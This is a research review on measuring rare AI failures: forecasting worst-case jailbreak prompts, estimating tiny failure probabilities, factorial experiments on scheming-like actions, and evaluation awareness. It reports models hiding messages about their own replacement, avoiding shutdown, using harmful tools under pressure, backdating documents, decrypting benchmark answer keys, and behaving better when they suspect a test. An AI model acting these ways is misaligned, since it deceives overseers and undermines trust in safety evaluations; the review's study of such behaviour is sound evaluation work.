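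The judge's false flags also add up with more samples. A judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of safe prompts at least once if each were sampled 10,000 times. The figure for Olmo suggests that this judge had a lower false-flag rate, at least on Olmo's answers.

### Forecasting the worst prompt in a larger deployment

Deployment involves far more prompts than any test, and some of them will have higher elicitation probabilities than anything the evaluator saw. Jones and colleagues forecast how high these will go from the way the highest values in the test are spaced:

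1. Estimate $p$ for every test prompt and convert it into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. The score rises with $p$: it is about −1.9 when $p$ is 0.001, −0.8 when $p$ is 0.1, and 2.3 when $p$ is 0.9.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, work out the fraction $S$ of test prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, $\log S = a\psi + b$.
3. To forecast the worst of $n$ deployment prompts, extend the line to $S = 1/n$. This gives $\psi_n = -(\log n + b)/a$, which converts back to a probability through $p_n = \exp(-\exp(-\psi_n))$.

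The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest of many independent draws approaches one of three forms. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, $\log S$ is nearly a straight line at the high end. Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel only informally, by analogy with how regularly models improve with more training, and rely mostly on its fit to their data.

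Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1%. Going from 100 to 1,000 prompts then reduces $-\log p$ from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. On the straight line, each further tenfold increase reduces it by the same factor, so the forecast is 4.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000. The evaluator should therefore expect one of 100,000 deployment prompts to fail about 13% of the time, even though no test prompt failed more than 1% of the time.

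Jones and colleagues tested the method on attempts to get 2024 Anthropic models to give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among as many as 90,000 deployment queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and were too low 34% of the time. A baseline that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test results, instead of a line to the ten highest, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they would make a developer overconfident.

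However, the predictions were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the baseline. To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer. A smaller test sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

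They also tried it on behaviour closer to a spontaneous tendency. They wrote 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Developers most need a forecast when no system prompt in the test has made the misaligned choice the more likely one, and in those cases the errors were 0.14 and 0.18.

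All of this assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. If users supply a trigger that the test set never contains, the ten highest scores come from unrelated prompts, and the line extended from them doesn't predict what the trigger will do. Testing more prompts from the same source doesn't help, so the evaluator has to search deliberately for failing prompts.

The method can miss a rare trigger even when the distributions match. With 1,000 test prompts, there is a 37% chance that none of them is one of Model B's bad prompts. The forecast works when failures become gradually more likely from one prompt to the next, but Model B's elicitation probabilities jump straight from 0 to 1, so there is no trend to extrapolate. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes fine-tuning models so that a forecast based on extreme value theory predicts their risk more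 accurately, which would help only when the probability of failure rises gradually.

### Estimating very low probabilities

The forecast needs an elicitation probability for each prompt, and low ones are expensive to measure. For a probability of about 1 in 100,000, an evaluator may need a million samples to see enough failures. Most of the recent work on this problem uses importance sampling, in which the evaluator samples from a modified model that fails more often and then corrects for the modification. If $P$ is the original model and $Q$ the modified one, the estimate from $k$ answers $o_i$ sampled from $Q$ is

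$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(o_i \mid x)}{Q(o_i \mid x)}\,B(o_i).$$

If the modified model, $Q$, is 100 times as likely as the original to write a particular failing answer, that answer counts as a hundredth of a failure. Angell and colleagues make $Q$ by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity to make refusals less likely. They can also switch back to the original model partway through an answer to keep the two models close. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in reply to harmless but leading questions. It requires access to the model's weights, so it is of little use to an outside evaluator who can only send prompts.

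In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained a modified copy of the model to produce the rare event. They estimated probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. For the rarest events on one model, 95% of repeated estimates were within about a factor of 16 of the true value. They used two small models and events they could check independently, such as whether a certain token (a word or part of one) appeared in the output, so that they had true values for comparison. It is unknown whether the method works as well for deception by a large model. A modified model may also learn one easy way to fail and miss others that the original model uses, which usually makes the estimate too low.

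Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a technique from physical simulation that needs no modified model. The original model writes many answers in parallel, and the evaluator pauses at intervals to see which look likely to end in a failure. Suppose 2 of 100 unfinished answers look likely to fail. Each answer starts with a weight of 0.01, so the two have a combined weight of 0.02. The evaluator replaces them with 50 copies weighted 0.0004 each, and thins the other 98 to 50 answers weighted 0.0196 each. The model then continues all 100. If 5 of the copies end in failure and no other answer does, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the evaluator picks the answers to copy, though poor choices make it noisier.

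The weighted method also gives developers realistic transcripts for diagnosing failures. Every answer comes from the unmodified model, so each failure is one it could have produced in normal use, whereas a steered model may write things the original almost never would. Evaluators can also get realistic examples by blending the model's usual word probabilities with those it gives when told to misbehave, and excluding any word whose usual probability is too low. They have deliberately raised the share of failures in this blended sample, so it is not the model's failure rate.

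These methods start from a fixed prompt, so they can measure Model A's small probability but cannot find Model B's bad prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies models that always give the same answer to the same input, so a rare output can come only from a rare input. Methods that search through possible inputs often find none that produces the output, and so estimate its probability as exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu instead sample the model's internal states, moving step by step towards states that would produce the output. This gives fewer zero estimates, but it relies on an approximation to the states that real inputs cause. They tested it only on models with one to four layers, far smaller than any commercial system.

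Even an accurate elicitation probability applies only to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without changing the meaning or adding tricks. They estimated that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" about 1 time in a million. For "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?", the estimate was 19%. An evaluator who reran only the original question would have called it safe, and one who reran only the riskiest rewording might have suspected that the topic was a trigger. Reruns can show that a prompt fails reliably, but the evaluator has to change the prompt to find out why.

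## Changing the circumstances one factor at a time

Once an evaluator knows that a prompt reliably makes a model fail, the next step is to change part of the prompt and sample again. If a model hides a message about its own replacement, the evaluator can take the replacement out of the scenario and see whether the model still hides the message. But a scenario has many features, and testing each one separately takes a new set of runs. It is more efficient to vary them all at random and work out afterwards which ones mattered.

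### An experiment with twelve factors

Järviniemi and colleagues changed the circumstances one factor at a time in 11 test environments based on six scenarios. In one environment, the model picks out the messages that a chief executive needs to see, and can leave out one that recommends discontinuing the model. In another, it filters spam and can throw away a security alert. In a third, a user asks it to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and it can fail to send it.

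They built 12 factors into these environments, with a few exceptions. They call six of the factors strategic, because a model with aims of its own should respond to them:

- whether the system prompt gives the model a goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what the people in the scenario want
- whether the model faces replacement or some milder threat
- whether people will review its actions
- whether the bad action would achieve anything
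- whether people can read its reasoning

The non-strategic factors are instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, instructions to act independently or to consult people, instructions on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the name of the tag the model puts around its reasoning.

For every run, a program drew a value for each factor independently of the others. If threats had appeared mostly in runs that also had a goal conflict, nobody could have told which of the two changed the behaviour. With independent draws, runs with and without a threat have the same mix of the other factors, on average. The experiment covered 628,653 runs of 23 models, the newest of which were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

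The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which gives the probability of an unsanctioned action as

$$P = \sigma\big(b + c_1(F_1) + c_2(F_2) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})\big).$$

Here $F_i$ is the value of factor $i$ in that run, $c_i(F_i)$ is the effect of that value, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Each combination of model and environment has its own starting level $b$. Adding an effect $c$ inside the brackets multiplies the odds of the behaviour, $P/(1-P)$, by $e^c$, which is called the odds ratio.

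Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs, which is odds of 0.0204. A factor with an odds ratio of 2 raises the odds to 0.0408, or a rate of 3.9%. Adding a second factor with an odds ratio of 4 raises the odds to 0.163 and the rate to 14%. An odds ratio of 2 roughly doubles a low rate but raises a 50% rate only to 67%. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer the odds scale because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change in behaviour than a rise from 50% to 54%, although both are four percentage points.

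They also suggest checking whether a model interferes with its shutdown less often when interfering would not change the outcome. If it does, that would be evidence that the model is trying to preserve itself.

### What the factors explained

The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, putting that goal in conflict with people's goals, telling the model not to act in ways people would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult people. UK AISI reports that goals and goal conflicts each changed the rate by a factor of about 1.5, so neither would turn a rare behaviour into a common one.

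These effects were fairly consistent in direction. When a goal or a goal conflict had a clear effect on one model in one environment, it raised the rate 92% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as a sign of a general propensity, since a quirk of one scenario would not reappear in the others. The direction was less consistent for threats, and even less so for human review.

Whether the bad action would work made little difference to whether the models took it, which is some evidence that they were not choosing it for its results. However, the researchers often described goal conflicts and threats over several paragraphs, while the information about whether an action would work was usually more subtle, and the models may have overlooked it.

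To compare the strategic factors with the rest, the researchers fitted the regression with the strategic factors only, with the non-strategic factors only, with all 12 and with none. If $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ are the log-likelihoods of these fits (a measure of how well each predicts the data), the strategic share is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A - D) + (C - B)\big]}{C - D}.$$

The numerator is the average of what the strategic factors add to an empty statistical model and what they add to one that already includes the other factors. The share was slightly over half, and most of the 17 AI models with enough data fell between 30% and 70%. A different choice of factors would have given a different share.

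This result is half of what the regression explains, so UK AISI overstates it by describing it as roughly half of all changes in behaviour. To measure how much the regression explains, Järviniemi and colleagues ran some configurations 30 times each for a few pairs of model and environment, and estimated the best prediction possible from the factors. Even with extra factors specific to each environment, the regression captured only about half of the predictable variation on average, and with the 12 main factors alone it often captured much less.

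More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict, especially the Claude 4.5 models. Much of this effect came from the chip purchase environment. Without a goal conflict, those models almost always sent the email. With one, they often asked the user for clarification first, which counted as unsanctioned because the decision was urgent. The researchers acknowledge that there may be nothing wrong with this, since a stronger conflict is a better reason to check.

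They repeated the analysis without this environment and three others in which the right behaviour was debatable. The effects of goals and goal conflicts became much smaller for the more capable half of the models, while most other effects stayed about the same. So the evidence that capable models act against people when their goals differ depends heavily on cases where the model may only have been careful.

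### Scenarios tuned until they fail

Järviniemi and colleagues had to rewrite their environments to get any failures, in some cases trying around a dozen modifications. This risks circular analysis, in which an evaluator tunes a scenario until the model fails and then treats any later drop in the failure rate as evidence about the cause.

Suppose an evaluator writes 20 versions of a scenario in which a model faces replacement, and the model's true failure rate is 2% in every version. The evaluator runs each version 50 times and keeps the one with the most failures. About four times out of five, the model will have failed at least three times in that version, a rate of 6% or more. The evaluator then removes the threat of replacement, runs the scenario another 50 times and sees one failure on average. The threat therefore seems to have at least tripled the failure rate, even though it had no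 effect.

Rerunning the chosen version before making the comparison would expose this mistake. It would not help if the tuned wording really does cause failures, but only in that exact form. Almost any change would then lower the failure rate, whether it removed the threat or renamed the company. One way to check is to make a similar-sized change that should not matter and see whether it lowers the rate as much as the change being tested.

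The researchers tested each rewrite on random combinations of factors and looked for rewrites that raised the average rate across all the combinations. They also chose the models for these tests at random. These precautions should have prevented them from tuning an environment to one combination or model.

The protection is incomplete because Järviniemi and colleagues more often sampled the conditions they suspected of causing failures. Goal conflict was present in 75% of runs, so the rewrites were tuned mostly on runs with a conflict, which could make the failure rate without a conflict look too low. They note this bias but do not consider it a major limitation. They are less confident that the results apply to ordinary use, since all 11 environments were built to provoke failures and some models' outputs showed suspicion of a test.

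Summerfield and colleagues made a broader objection in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI to earlier attempts to teach apes language. They criticised the AI research for relying on anecdotes, lacking clear hypotheses and control conditions, and exaggerating its findings. A transcript of a model blackmailing someone shows that this can happen, but not what caused it or how often to expect it.

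The twelve-factor experiment is partly a reply to this criticism, and Summerfield himself advised on it. The researchers registered their questions in advance, compared each condition with an alternative and published every transcript. These steps answer much of the complaint about method but do not establish why the models behaved as they did. Järviniemi and colleagues avoid the word "misaligned" because many of their cases have other plausible explanations, and they say their work gives no direct evidence on whether models scheme. UK AISI goes further in its summary, saying the results support the claim that earlier one-off cases were partly due to genuine misalignment. The paper's caution seems more justified, given how much the effect of goal conflict shrank without the debatable environments.

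### Triggers that need several conditions at once

The regression assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other factors are. Statisticians call it an interaction when one factor's effect depends on another. A trigger that needs several conditions together is an extreme example of an interaction.

Järviniemi and colleagues barely tested for interactions. They checked whether the likely success of the bad action mattered more when the model had a goal, when nobody would review its actions, or under certain instructions about reasoning, and found no significant interactions. They did not test further because interactions are harder to estimate, tend to average out across models and environments, and are probably smaller than the factors' separate effects. These are good reasons when looking for general trends, but weaker ones when looking for a hidden trigger,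 because the failure may occur only when certain factors combine.

For example, a model might always misbehave when eight yes-or-no factors are all present, and 1% of the time otherwise. If each factor is present in half of the runs, all eight occur together in one run out of $2^8 = 256$. The average failure rate is 1.8% with any given factor present and 1% with it absent, so each factor seems to have only a mild effect. A regression that gives each factor a separate effect would predict a failure rate of about 10% with all eight present, although the true rate is 100%.

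Triggers that combine fewer factors are easier to notice. If the trigger needed only three factors, the failure rate would be 26% when any one of them was present and 1% when it was absent.

The sample may also contain too few examples of the combination. The experiment averaged about 2,500 runs per pair of model and environment, enough to include an evenly drawn combination of eight factors about ten times. But the researchers drew some values in only 5% of runs, including the strictest instruction to consult people, the most detailed warning against misalignment, and a notice that people were monitoring the model's reasoning. A trigger that needed those three values together would occur once in 8,000 runs, so most pairs would never have included it.

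Interactions can also make a factor's effects cancel out in an average. Adding irrelevant material to the environment made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's models misbehave less. An evaluator who looked only at the average across companies could conclude that the extra material had little effect.

An evaluator who already has a failing prompt can avoid testing every combination of features. Twelve candidate features can be present or absent in 4,096 combinations, but removing them one at a time takes only 12 comparisons. If the trigger needs eight of them, removing any of the eight will stop the behaviour. This method fails when two features are interchangeable, because removing either one leaves the other. The evaluator should therefore also add the suspected features to a harmless prompt and check that the behaviour appears.

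### A trigger made from a history and a sentence

Starting from a harmless prompt and adding one feature at a time can miss even a two-part trigger. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models 100 short scenarios in which three harmful actions had already taken place. In one scenario, a student has joined a chat to get a leaked exam, paid for it and used it to plan their revision. The model must choose the next action from two safe options, such as telling the instructor, and two unsafe ones, such as continuing to use the exam.

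With a neutral system prompt, four leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI always chose a safe option. Rodríguez Salgado then added one sentence to the system prompt, telling the model that its behaviour must stay consistent with the strategy shown in the history. The table gives the share of unsafe choices for some of the 17 models.

| Model | Harmful history, neutral prompt | Harmful history, added sentence |
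|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% | 100% |

The sentence had little effect on its own. When all three earlier actions were safe, no model made unsafe choices in more than 8% of scenarios. For the first four models in the table, the harmful history also had little effect without the sentence. An evaluator who tested these models by adding the history and the sentence separately to a harmless prompt would have concluded that neither mattered.

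The amount of harmful history needed to trigger unsafe choices varied between models. With the added sentence, one harmful action was enough for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to choose an unsafe option every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 44% of scenarios after one harmful action and 98% after two. GPT-5.5 stayed at 3% or below after one and rose to 76% after two. A trigger can therefore vary in strength, and an evaluator who tests only a weak version may miss it.

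Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made unsafe choices in most scenarios even with the neutral prompt, which looks more like a general tendency to continue whatever is under way. But that rate dropped from 76% to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado changed the order of the options, so part of it came from a preference for certain positions in the list. The jump in Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 remained after reordering, at 91% and 95%.

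The exact percentages are uncertain. Each came from one answer per scenario, with reasoning turned off wherever the provider allowed it. Opus 4.7 made unsafe choices 91% of the time in the main experiment but only about 70% in the follow-up, although both used three harmful actions and the same sentence.

It is also debatable whether this counts as a propensity. The sentence tells the model to continue the earlier strategy, so a model that makes an unsafe choice may be following instructions rather than misbehaving unasked. Still, some models did more than continue the strategy. In a scenario about a student who had discarded inconvenient survey responses, nine of the 17 models chose to backdate a document to make the exclusions look planned. The experiment is good evidence that an ordinary-looking instruction can be half of a trigger, but it does not show how often developers or users would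 write such an instruction.

### Pressure and wording

Some changes add an incentive to misbehave. Sehwag and colleagues gave each model a safe tool that always returned errors and a harmful one that worked, and sent it up to 12 messages of increasing pressure. Depending on the scenario, the messages described a shrinking deadline, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to the model, offers of more authority, or weaker oversight. Across 12 models released in 2024 and 2025, use of the harmful tool rose from 18.6% of scenarios before any pressure to 46.9% by the end. The rate rose from 3.7% to 77.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 2.2% to 10.5% for OpenAI's o3.

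However, more than the pressure differs between these two sets of figures. Before any pressure, the model has up to 12 turns in which to use the harmful tool. By the end it has had up to 156, in 13 rounds, and using the tool once in any of them counts. If pressure made no difference, and GPT-4o had the same 4.7% chance of using the harmful tool in every round, it would do so at some point in

$$1 - (1 - 0.047)^{13} \approx 46.5\%$$

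of scenarios. The actual figure was 46.1%. By the same calculation, only Gemini 2.0 Flash ended clearly above the rate that extra rounds could produce on their own.

Pressure may still have had an effect. Extra rounds probably add less than the calculation assumes, because a model that resists in one round of a scenario is likely to resist in the next. Also, more than 90% of GPT-4o's harmful calls came immediately after a pressure message, although a neutral reminder that the task was unfinished might have had the same effect. To measure the effect of pressure, an evaluator should compare pressure messages with an equal number of neutral ones.

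Rewording a prompt is the smallest change an evaluator can make. Järviniemi and colleagues found that minor rephrasing of the user's instructions had practically no effect on the failure rate in their environments. The failure rate did depend on the substance of the task, such as how serious a problem had to be before the model should report it, or whether a security alert read like something from a film. This may seem to contradict Angell and colleagues, who found that a rewording could make a harmful answer far more likely.

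The two findings are compatible because the regression estimates an average. If a rewording raises the rate for some models and lowers it for others, its average effect can be zero even though it changes behaviour a lot. An evaluator can check for this by measuring how much each result changes, regardless of direction, and comparing that with how much it changes when the original prompt is rerun.

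A rewording that removes information can have a more consistent effect. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tool innocuous names, its average use under full pressure rose from 46.9% to 64.2%, and all 12 models used it more often. This is evidence that the models share a tendency to rely on a tool's name, and an evaluator can predict that the same tendency will appear with other tools.

### Whether a propensity carries over to new tasks

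If a model has a broad propensity, measuring it on one set of tasks should help to predict its behaviour on others. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested this with their two-sided model, which gives each task a band of tolerable values from $b_l$ to $b_u$. In the full version, the chance that a model with propensity $\theta$ succeeds is

$$P = \frac{\sigma\big(a'(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u - \theta)\big)}{\sigma(a'r)^2}, \qquad a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1,$$

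where $r$ is half the width of the band. The denominator makes success certain in the middle of the band, however narrow the band is. The adjustment from $a$ to $a'$ makes the edges of narrow bands sharper, so that the chance of success is close to one half at either edge.

One of their examples offers a choice between a guaranteed $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a very cautious model and a reckless one both choose badly. The tolerable band for risk aversion on this task runs from −3 to 1. With $a = 1$, the formula gives a model with a risk aversion of 0 a 90% chance of success, and a model with a risk aversion of 2 a 17% chance. But on another task with a band from −1 to 3, the more cautious model would succeed 90% of the time.

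Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 assign a band to each task using a written scale, then found the value of $\theta$ that best fitted a model's successes and failures. Since the bands come from the tasks and not from the model's answers, the same $\theta$ can be used to predict how the model will do on tasks it has never attempted. They pushed models from six families towards either extreme of each trait and found that propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. Predictions were better when they used both propensities and capabilities than when they used only one.

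The traits were a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and a tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. The researchers measured them with easy multiple-choice questions designed to bring them out. Deception and sabotage may be harder to predict. They also need only one side of the model, since no task requires a minimum amount of sabotage. Without the lower limit, the chance of failure becomes

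$$\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_u)\big),$$

so each scenario has a threshold, and a model with a stronger tendency should fail more often in every scenario.

The counts from Järviniemi and colleagues do not fit this pattern. When the task was to compile a review that included an incorrect automated decision, GPT-5 failed to flag the decision in 30% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to in 17%. When the model could hide a message recommending its own discontinuation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 25% of runs and GPT-5 in none of 347. A single tendency to misbehave that is stronger in one model than in the other cannot produce both results.

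GPT-5 also had no failures in the other nine environments, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 11, at rates from 8% to 92%. Gemini's failures are at least consistent with a broad propensity, but GPT-5's are not. The researchers warn that some failures in the review task may come from confusion about what the model was supposed to do. An evaluator could test this by rewriting the review instructions. With a larger set of tests, such as the battery by Romero, Li and colleagues, an evaluator could similarly estimate a model's propensity from half of the tests, predict its results on the rest, and look for a condition that explains any large errors.

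## When the condition is that the model thinks it is being tested

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is probably being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, whether the model states it or only represents it internally. It is harder to study than a condition such as a date or a format, because it can be present in almost everything an evaluator runs and absent from most of what users send. An evaluator can vary a scenario's topic, wording and threat and still leave this condition in place every time. Telling a model that people will review its actions, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, is different from making it think it is being tested, because companies also monitor real use.

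Let $p_T$ be a model's failure rate when it takes a situation for a test, and $p_U$ its failure rate when it takes the situation for real use. If it takes a share $a$ of situations for tests, its overall failure rate is

$$r = a\,p_T + (1-a)\,p_U.$$

Suppose a model thinks it is being tested in 90% of an evaluator's scenarios but only 5% of real conversations. If it misbehaves 10% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and 1% of the time when it suspects a test, the evaluator will measure a rate of 1.9%, while users will encounter a rate of almost 10%. A broad propensity then looks rare. If the two misbehaviour rates are swapped, the evaluator will measure 9.1% and users will encounter about 1.5%, so an artefact of testing looks like a broad propensity.

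Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, was more prone to misbehaviour than it appeared in tests. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the model recognised many of Anthropic's test scenarios and generally behaved unusually well when it did. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content, misbehaviour increased in some tests.

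An evaluator can also make the opposite error and mistake a failure that depends on being tested for a general tendency to cheat. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, and decrypted its answers. Users' questions rarely come with an encrypted answer key, so this failure depends on there being a test. A model that looks for answer keys could do so in law, medicine and history benchmarks, and an evaluator might conclude that it cheats everywhere. Supporting that conclusion would require finding similar shortcuts in tasks with no score to gain.

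### Counting mentions of a test

The simplest measure is the share of transcripts in which the model mentions that it may be in a test. Sonnet 4.5 pointed out the test or refused to answer about 13% of the time, much more often than earlier models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model.

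The models released between these dates show no steady trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes an automated audit of about 3,200 sessions in which one model probes another in simulated scenarios. Opus 5 mentioned testing less than the three earlier models in the comparison, and Anthropic does not know why. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic reported more stated awareness of being tested in that model than in other recent models, but data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite.

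The figure also depends on the scenario. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Opus 5 as a research assistant with opportunities to sabotage AI safety research. The model mentioned a possible test in 9.8% of runs that started from scratch and in 2.8% of runs where it had to continue a transcript in which sabotage had already begun.

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open-weight models 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark and sampled three answers to each. A judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of any model's answers. To see what the models represented internally, they built a probe:

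1. They took 16 pairs of short prompts from an earlier study. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator.
2. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the two, which gave a direction from "test" to "real use".
3. They scored new prompts by how far the model's activity lay along that direction.

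In the best layer of each model, the probe scored a random real conversation as more like real use than a random benchmark prompt more than 70% of the time. But a prompt's score poorly predicted whether the model would mention testing. The correlation was below 0.19 for every model and layer, and for four of the six models the highest correlation was no better than with random directions. Real conversations also differ from benchmark prompts in subject and style, and the probe may partly be detecting that.

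To check whether a model thinks it is being tested without saying so, Anthropic uses a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short descriptions. In one test, Opus 5 counted a receipt twice while auditing expenses. Nothing in the prompt or the model's output mentioned a grader, but the descriptions at that point included "maybe the grader is lenient". Anthropic selected this transcript from a set already flagged as concerning, so it does not show how common such cases are.

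Anthropic also has a judge model score audit transcripts for whether this internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) gives the share of transcripts that met this standard:

| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
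| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

An evaluator could therefore report that Opus 5 was aware of being tested in 2.8%, 9.8% or 32% of cases, depending on the test and the measure. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because a judge's reading that awareness influenced a choice is weaker evidence than an experiment in which changing the awareness also changes the choice.

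Stated awareness can also correlate with good behaviour without causing it. Suppose an evaluator runs two scenarios 100 times each. In a melodramatic one, the model mentions a test in 80 runs and never misbehaves. In a mundane one, it mentions a test in 20 runs and misbehaves 20% of the time, whether or not it mentions a test. When the two scenarios are pooled, the failure rate is 4% in runs that mention a test and 16% in the rest. Awareness made no difference within either scenario, but the pooled rates make it look as if it cut failures by three quarters.

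### Comparing artificial and realistic scenarios

An evaluator can narrow down the cause by giving the model the same opportunity to misbehave in an obviously artificial scenario and in a realistic one. If the failure rate differs, some part of the change in realism probably matters. But realistic versions tend to be longer and more detailed, and either difference could also affect the rate.

The realistic version must also be hard for the model to tell from real deployment. Souly and colleagues reported in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (April 2026) that none of the models they tested could reliably tell their scenarios from real deployment data. By July, UK AISI had found prompts that drew out this ability better, and every model it tested alongside Opus 5 could tell the two apart when asked. Shown a piece of deployment data and a synthetic reproduction of it, Opus 5 picked correctly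 95% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The April result may therefore have reflected the researchers' prompts as much as the realism of their scenarios.

These percentages measure how well models can identify a test when someone asks. A model with that ability may not consider the question while it is working. UK AISI also suspects that the models relied partly on the stakes to identify tests, since its sabotage scenarios are more serious than most deployment data. A model that treats high stakes as a sign of testing might mistake a real emergency for a test.

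If the model recognises both versions as tests most of the time, the comparison will understate the effect of awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of situations it thinks are real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 95% of the artificial scenarios and 85% of the realistic ones, the failure rates will be 1% and 3%. The evaluator will see a difference of two percentage points, although the true effect of awareness is 20 points. If the model recognises both versions equally often, the failure rates will be the same.

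### Comparing tests with real use

Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by using real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did in their simulated deployment. According to *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as tests, but it gave that label to almost all tasks from traditional tests such as the coding benchmark SWE-Bench.

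The close match between 5.4% and 5.1% is encouraging, but the model may still have been able to tell real and simulated conversations apart. A model might rarely label either as a test and still pick out the simulated one if shown both, as Opus 5 did with UK AISI's reproductions. It is also harder to keep a simulation realistic when the model uses tools, because the simulation has to supply the tools' results. In the online discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues, one participant cited tool errors as an example of what makes a model suspect a test.

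Williams and colleagues report that, for behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately challenging prompts. Awareness of being tested might explain part of that gap, but challenging prompts also differ in content from most users' requests. Similarly, a failure that first appears in use need not mean that the model behaved better in tests because it recognised them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes new failures during internal use of a long-running model, and points out that a model that persists for longer has more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

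Samples of real use also contain few examples of rare, dangerous situations, and OpenAI considers traditional tests better for these. Companies keep usage logs private, so outside evaluators lack access to them. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examine whether public conversations could replace those logs.

### Altering the internal representation

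The most direct experiment is to change the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Researchers do this by steering the model along a direction such as the one Heidari and colleagues found. The prompt stays the same, so differences in length, topic or stakes cannot explain the result.

In Sonnet 4.5, steering greatly reduced mentions of testing and increased misbehaviour in some cases, but the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested accounted for part of the improvement over those models. It suggested that recognising a test may remind the model of its ethical principles, and did not think the model was trying to fool the evaluators. Either way, the failure rate in use could be higher than in the test, so the motive makes little difference to a forecast.

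*Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a more uneven result. Steering against awareness made the model more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Evaluators should therefore estimate the effect separately for each behaviour.

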